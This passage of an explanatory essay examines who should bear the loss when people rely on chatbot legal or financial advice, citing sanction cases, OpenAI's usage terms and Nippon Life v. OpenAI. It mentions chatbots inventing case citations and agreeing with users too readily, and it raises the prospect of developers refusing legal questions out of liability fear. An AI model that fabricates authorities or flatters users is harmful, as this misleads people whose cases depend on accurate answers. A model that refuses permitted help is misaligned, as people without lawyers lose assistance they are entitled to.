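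The lawyers who filed invented cases usually had the knowledge to catch them but didn't check. Relying on a chatbot this way is unreasonable by almost any standard, since checking takes minutes, a client's case may depend on it, and it is part of a lawyer's job. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". Trusting a colleague to have checked may not be an excuse either. Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco fined a law firm partner over invented citations in a junior lawyer's brief.

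People without lawyers can look up a case too, and Hicks's organization, Free Law Project, offers free tools for this. But looking up cases won't catch every error. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing, apparently written by a chatbot, that cited the law accurately, though none of it was relevant to the case. A lay person who looked up every citation would have found nothing wrong. Missing that kind of error is more excusable than citing a case that doesn't exist.

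Courts can still make such people pay. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments in an unfair dismissal claim. The commission thought he should have realised the claim was bound to fail. Like Rivers, it asked what a reasonable person would have concluded, but it reached the opposite result. The employee's A$1,230 and Moffatt's C$650.88 are well-documented losses, but they came from a legal claim and a plane fare, so they don't show how much people lose by following a chatbot's advice on investments, taxes or pensions.

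### Who should bear the loss

One view is that responsibility lies mainly with the user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the lawyer Brenda Leong, who says people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. OpenAI's terms support this view. Since October 2025, its *Usage Policies* have prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" when given "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Nippon Life alleges that earlier terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice, which would matter because the claimant started asking for it in January 2025.

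It's unclear whether the ban covers Carol. "Provision" normally means giving something to others, so the clause would clearly apply to a business that used OpenAI's model to advise tenants without involving a lawyer. Carol only wants advice for herself. The clause also doesn't mention financial advice by name, and whether advice about a pension requires a license depends on the country. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's notice to clients, says that people can still ask OpenAI's chatbot legal, medical and financial questions, and describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

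Such terms could nevertheless weaken a user's claim, whether or not they change what users do. In a case like Moffatt's, the company is liable only if the customer's reliance was reasonable, and that reliance looks less reasonable if the company has told people not to rely on the chatbot's answers. But if a chatbot gives Carol a definite answer about her deposit, she can fairly assume that its maker meant it to answer such questions, so a clause in the terms of use is weak evidence that she should have known not to rely on the answer.

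The case for holding a company responsible for its chatbot's answers is strongest when they concern the company's own rules. Air Canada knew its refund policy, chose to put a chatbot on its website, and could have tested what the chatbot told customers about bereavement fares. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot can't test its answers about every airline's fares and every country's tenancy law.

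Another argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can train a model to agree with users less or to invent fewer cases. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is really about an unsafe product. It says OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam and met a real demand for legal help, but had not designed ChatGPT to provide that help safely. A developer has less control over what users leave out. If Carol doesn't mention that her pension comes from a former employer, a correct statement of the general rule can still mislead her. The developer could train the model to ask, but can't anticipate every fact that matters.

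Making developers liable for every mistake could also lead them to refuse legal questions. Nippon Life wants the court to stop OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois, and its complaint quotes a definition of legal practice that includes all legal advice to clients. An order that broad might protect some people from bad advice, but it would also take away help from those who can't afford a lawyer. OpenAI makes this point when it calls ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice". Kalish thinks the company wants to have it both ways, promoting ChatGPT's help with court documents while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are compatible if ChatGPT only explains the law and helps with drafting, as a library or a form might. They are harder to reconcile when it tells someone what to do about her own case, which is often what a person without a lawyer needs most.

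For such a person, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all. Suppose a tenant's landlord owes her €300 and the only available lawyer charges €300, so hiring him would gain her nothing. A chatbot tells her how to make a claim. If there is a 75 percent chance that its advice is right and she wins, and she would otherwise lose a €50 court fee, following it is worth 0.75 × 300 − 0.25 × 50, or about €210 on average. It is therefore reasonable for her to rely on the chatbot despite the one in four chance that it is wrong. If the losing side also had to pay €1,200 in costs, she would lose about €90 on average and would do better to drop the claim. According to the Hindustan Times article, higher courts in Australia often make the loser pay costs, but lower courts and tribunals usually don't.

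It is not clear how many people benefit from this kind of help. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. The Hindustan Times article cites two unpublished studies of American courts in which people without lawyers filed far more documents with AI, but their low success rates did not seem to change. More people can still win at the same success rate if more people sue. If AI raised the number who sue from 1,000 to 1,600 and 5 percent still succeeded, the number who win would rise from 50 to 80, and the number who lose from 950 to 1,520.

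Those extra lawsuits burden the courts and the other side as well as the people who lose them. A judge in Washington State told Law360 that people without lawyers used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. Somebody has to read each one, and the other side often has to pay a lawyer to answer it. A tenant with a €300 claim can reasonably decide that a chatbot's advice is worth the risk to her, but that decision doesn't account for the burden a mistaken claim puts on her landlord and the court.
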